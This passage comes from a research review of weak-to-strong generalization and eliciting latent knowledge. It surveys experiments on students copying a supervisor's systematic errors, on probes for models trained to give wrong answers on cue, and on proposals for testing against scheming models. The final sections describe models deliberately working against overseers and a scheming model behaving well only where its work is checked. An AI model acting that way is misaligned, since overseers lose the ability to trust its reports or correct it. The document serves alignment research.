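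Training on easy problems looks more effective in experiments with other training methods. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), small models trained by reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 of MATH did about as well as models trained on all five levels. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.0 per cent on level 4 when trained without the hardest problems, and 12.5 per cent when trained with them. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems helped with hard ones under every method tried except plain fine-tuning. However, models gained almost nothing, or got worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned from a teacher model's feedback generally did worse when trained on only very easy or only very hard mathematics than when trained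 on a mixture.

Training on easy examples can also elicit something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on harder questions alongside methods that use no labels. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, the answers from nearly every method, including the probe, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

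The same kind of probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, did surprisingly well at spotting malicious computer commands. It ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one 87 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67 per cent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results don't directly contradict Hase and colleagues'. But the results suggest that ordinary benchmarks make easy-to-hard methods look more reliable than they are, because they rarely contain anything more salient to the model than the truth.

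Hase and colleagues' finding is most reliable for capable models, moderate gaps in difficulty and light training on a familiar kind of question. It does not reliably predict what happens when the gap is very wide, or when something other than truth also fits the labels on the easy questions.

### Questions that experts can answer

Even a perfect SGR would leave ARC's problem open. Hase and colleagues could mark their college questions only because experts know the answers. Hase calls them "hard test questions that we secretly know the label to", standing in for questions that nobody can label. Suppose a model knows the truth in every case. It could have learned any of three ways of answering from correct 3rd-grade labels:

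| What the model reports | 3rd-grade training question | College test question | Question that experts get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| What an expert would say | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| What a 3rd-grader would say | Correct | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

The experiments are evidence against the bottom row, since a model that answered like a 3rd-grader would have failed college science. This is mildly reassuring, but the correct labels contained none of the mistakes a 3rd-grader would make, so training on them did little to encourage imitating a 3rd-grader. A model that says what an expert would say gets the same score on every training and test question as a model that reports its own knowledge. If the experts who wrote the answer key made a mistake, the model imitating them would score higher.

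Harder exams won't separate the two as long as experts supply the answers. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike acknowledges that tests of this kind will stop working once there is nobody more expert to ask. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) likewise argues that developers using AI for alignment research can't directly measure how well training on easier tasks carries over to work they can't judge. They would need either better ways of judging that work or a theory good enough to predict how models generalize.

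Some questions have recorded answers that people are bad at guessing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses one such task, predicting a writer's gender. Human labels on it were only 60 per cent accurate, and pretrained models could do much better. A model that always gave the human answer would score 60 per cent, even if it were capable of a higher score.

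## Whether the strong model copies its supervisor: tests, theory and the dispute

Training on flawed labels can reward a student for copying its supervisor, but the strength of that reward depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One student always gives the true answer, and another always gives the answer the supervisor would give.

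If the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that a student can learn, the copier matches all 100 labels and the truthful student matches only 70. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the copier. If the errors are random, nobody can predict which labels will be wrong. The true answer to each question then has a 70 per cent chance of matching the label, so no student can expect to match more labels than the truthful one.

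Most supervisors probably make errors of both kinds. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors are on the 20 longest questions and the other ten are random. The student that matches the most labels gets those 20 questions wrong and the rest right. It matches 90 labels and answers 80 questions correctly, ten more than its supervisor, even though it has copied every mistake it could predict. A positive PGR is therefore weak evidence that a student isn't copying.

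### Tests with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues built versions of all three cases. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

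They then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. They also tested both kinds of error together by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the noise was added.

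Burns and colleagues found that the pattern of errors also mattered when they fine-tuned whole models on language datasets. They made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them quickly. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, each prompt ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's weak label as somebody's opinion and asking what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 figure has a margin of 0.108 either way, so it is compatible with no gain, although the confidence loss did help on several tasks. The loss may have helped so little because the student's predictions may already be copies of the weak labels by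 the time it takes full effect.

A future model won't usually find its supervisor's opinion in the prompt. But if it can predict that opinion accurately, it hardly needs to.

### Copying in the main experiments

Students in the main experiments copied some of their supervisors' errors too. On reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training examples once. The student could not have been memorizing examples it had yet to see, so it was probably learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest, which doesn't require correct labels, gave only about a third of that gain.

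The student's agreement with its supervisor measures copying more directly. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 85 per cent, the student must have repeated the supervisor's errors on at least 15 per cent of questions. With naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

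Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn those errors. This is compatible with the fall in accuracy during training, since a large student can pick up errors as it trains and still end up with fewer than a small student. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

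### Why a student might be unable to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how a student can correct errors that aren't random. The supervisor in its example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label.

A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. A student that works from a pretrained model's representation of the whole review may not be able to. Suppose an enthusiastic review calls the villain horrible and so gets the wrong label. The student represents it much like other enthusiastic reviews that have the right label. Copying the mistake would mean getting some of those wrong as well, so the student would lose more matches with the supervisor's labels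 than it gained.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's errors. In its simplest form, for a student that always gives similar examples the same answer, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, and c measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones through similarity. Two film reviews are similar if one could be a paraphrase of the other. The bound also requires the student to fit the labels reasonably well. A higher c limits copying more tightly, and the last term is negative once c exceeds two thirds.

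They tested this on real reviews, using a slightly tighter version of the bound:

| True sentiment | Wrong labels | c | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where the connections were weaker, it did slightly worse than the supervisor.

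The theory is less reassuring in a case like the SmartVault. A vault with a perfectly hacked camera looks safe to a person, but a predictor that can detect the hack may represent it as most similar to other hacked vaults, which carry the same wrong label. The student could then copy the error without fitting the labels on other examples any worse. A student with a better model of the situation than its supervisor's could therefore copy the supervisor's errors more easily.

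### What pretraining contributes

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 examine what the student needs to know beforehand. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that a two-layer network can use a weak supervisor's outputs to efficiently learn the feature a task depends on. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of a small region of its representation rather than the size of the whole input. The proof assumes that pretraining has located this region and that the supervisor is nearly right about the task.

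The proof also guarantees only that the student's error will be at most about as high as the supervisor's. The student surpasses the supervisor only because it keeps knowledge the specialized supervisor never had, about other tasks. The proof therefore helps explain how weak labels could bring out existing knowledge, but not how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model pretraining as finding the main direction of variation in artificial, normally distributed data. A student that starts from a random point learns essentially nothing about a hard concept, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth can move closer, until the supervisor's bias limits further progress. Their theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it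 with the supervisor's, so it doesn't by itself show that the student will end up closer to the truth than its supervisor.

In their simulations, well-pretrained students did come out ahead, quickly. With much longer training, they slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level.

Yao and colleagues also tested language models at successive stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors, models with about a billion parameters, labelled which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions of the larger models failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions did beat them, and performance then levelled off. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, at least for reward modelling. It is weaker evidence about copying, because none of this pretraining was meant to make the larger models good at predicting their supervisors.

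### Knowledge the supervisor adds

Some of the student's improvement may not come from latent knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor was to its student, meaning how much more the two agreed than would be expected by chance given their accuracies. Students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

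Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy. Once Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. They note that they haven't shown similarity causes the smaller gains.

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues compared each student with its supervisor and with a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels. When the copy was right and the supervisor was wrong, students were right 71.9 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to elicitation. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, students were right 42.2 per cent of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Chance differences between the student and the copy could explain part of the second figure, because a student that disagrees with a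 wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right.

The supervisors in this experiment were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the untrained students, so they had something to teach. The students finished 7.4 points above where they started. A PGR score counts improvement from both teaching and elicitation, but only elicitation bears on ELK, because a supervisor can't teach the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

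### Models that give two different answers

A student may also represent the truth internally while giving its supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of this on a subset of their language datasets. A linear probe trained on correct labels was 72 per cent accurate on the original strong model and 78 per cent accurate on the same model after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the strong model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the truth easier for a linear probe to extract, but the probe itself still had to be trained on correct labels.

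Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) asked in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* whether correct labels on easy questions would be enough. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

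They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where the model's answer is the same as the true answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. This resembles ARC's problem of two reporters that fit the training data equally well, with the model's own output in place of a human's belief. Bob's questions can show which one the probe learned, because the model's answer and the true answer can differ there.

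The best kind of probe mostly tracked the truth. It recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hardest questions, and 89 per cent without the added shift from easy to hard questions. On Bob's hardest questions, it ranked a true answer above a false one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for probes trained on Bob's answers and 87 per cent for probes trained on correct labels for Alice's questions.

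Probes on middle layers usually gave the true answer regardless of the name, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on the training questions as at the best layer. This choice requires no labels from Bob's questions. They also showed a detector only Alice's easy questions, and it flagged Bob's hard ones as unusual with high accuracy.

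This is some of the most relevant evidence on ELK, because the true and untruthful answers differ by design. But the researchers had trained each model to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. Bob's mistakes also follow fairly simple rules, whereas a human simulator would have to predict what a person would believe. And results from a probe trained on clean labels don't show how fine-tuning on flawed labels would affect a model.

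Later work has tried other ways to find out what a model knows but does not say. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both with methods that examine the model's internals and with methods that do not. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within a model to reveal its latent knowledge, instead of using an external tool to interpret its internal activity.

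### Whether copying would return in stronger models

The best reason for optimism is that larger students copied fewer errors. If that trend continued, copying might matter less for superhuman models than it does now. Burns and colleagues are more cautious. They think future models will probably predict people far better than OpenAI's students could predict small models, a difference they call imitation saliency. As one check, they suggest having 3rd-graders label data for today's strongest models to test whether the models copy human errors.

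Theory also gives a reason to expect copying to return. On Lang and colleagues' account, a student does better than its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making others. A more capable student can draw finer distinctions, and more data gives it more chances to learn them. With a large enough capability gap and enough labels, it should learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. The trend in OpenAI's experiments doesn't refute this, since the experiments covered a limited range of models and fairly small amounts of fine-tuning data.

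Besides stopping training early, developers could limit the total influence of the weak labels. In Bayesian terms, each label would shift the odds in favour of an answer without making it certain. The shifts would have to shrink as labels accumulate, because ten labels that each double the odds of the same hypothesis multiply them by 1,024. If the first label multiplied the odds by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root and so on, the total effect could never exceed a factor of 4.

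A student with strong prior reasons to believe the truth could then keep believing it, however many flawed labels it saw. The limit is hard to choose, because a student may not learn what the supervisor is asking for if the limit is too low, and goes back to copying the supervisor if it is too high. The limit also doesn't help a student whose prior knowledge already favours the supervisor's mistake.

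Deception is a separate problem. OpenAI's plan assumes that base models don't deceive. In a response to OpenAI's paper, Ansh Radhakrishnan recommends evaluating methods both with and without that assumption. If models aren't scheming, meaning deliberately working against their overseers, researchers can withhold the correct answers in some field and see how well a method does without them. To test a method on models that are scheming, one team could build models designed to defeat it while another team tries to make it work anyway.

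Radhakrishnan thinks the second test would often be too harsh on weak-to-strong methods. Some of these methods examine a model's internals, so the attacking team would have to be allowed to alter those internals, probably in ways a real scheming model could not. But he sees no other way to become confident that the methods would work on such a model. He doesn't consider this problem fatal, and recommends combining the methods with scalable oversight, which means strengthening the supervisor, often with help from AI. For example, a person comparing two replies could ask the model to criticize both, and the developers could then train only on the comparisons the person was confident about.

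He also suggests having a stronger model learn from a person assisted by a weaker one, with noise added to the labels to discourage copying. The evidence that noise helps is weak. Burns and colleagues tried adding random errors to weak labels and found that students copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Their test with 300 features also suggests that noise doesn't help, since the student removed the noise and kept the systematic errors.

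Radhakrishnan also proposes avoiding training on weak labels where possible. In some hard fields, people may already be able to judge the work well, and he tentatively offers the design of secure cryptographic protocols as an example. Developers could train a model in such a field with reliable labels and hope that its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. The model would have to generalize to a new subject but not necessarily to a harder one, which he expects to be easier. He acknowledges that a scheming model could probably tell the two fields apart and behave well only where people can check its work.
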